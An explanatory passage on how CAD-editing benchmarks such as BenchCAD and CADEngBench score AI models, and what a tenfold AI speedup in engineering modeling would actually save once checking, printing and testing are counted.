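If the old part has an IoU of 0.90 and the edited one 0.95, the model has closed half of the gap to 1 and scores 0.5. CADEngBench instead requires the requested change to be correct and the protected features to stay the same. Just over half of CADEngBench's parts come from BenchCAD, but the two tests are scored differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Neither test establishes how well a model would revise a user's bracket. Keeping the CAD program as well as the STL file helps, because the program stores the dimensions as numbers that the model can change.

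### What a tenfold speedup would require

In the test by Chen and colleagues, the fastest system, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex software, averaged 14.4 minutes per task. A tenfold speedup would cut a three-hour modeling job to 18 minutes. A 14.4-minute run would then leave the engineer less than four minutes to check the dimensions and correct any errors.

The engineer could do other work while the model runs, then spend time only on checking and correcting the result. But the result often needs correcting. On 85 of the 100 tasks, none of the 13 systems achieved a perfect score, although a correct shape sometimes loses points because the system built it in an unusual way.

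Modeling is also only one part of making a prototype, so a tenfold speedup in Pathak's modeling could shorten the whole project by much less. For example, if modeling takes up 20% of a project, making it ten times faster shortens the project by only 18%, because printing and testing take as long as before.
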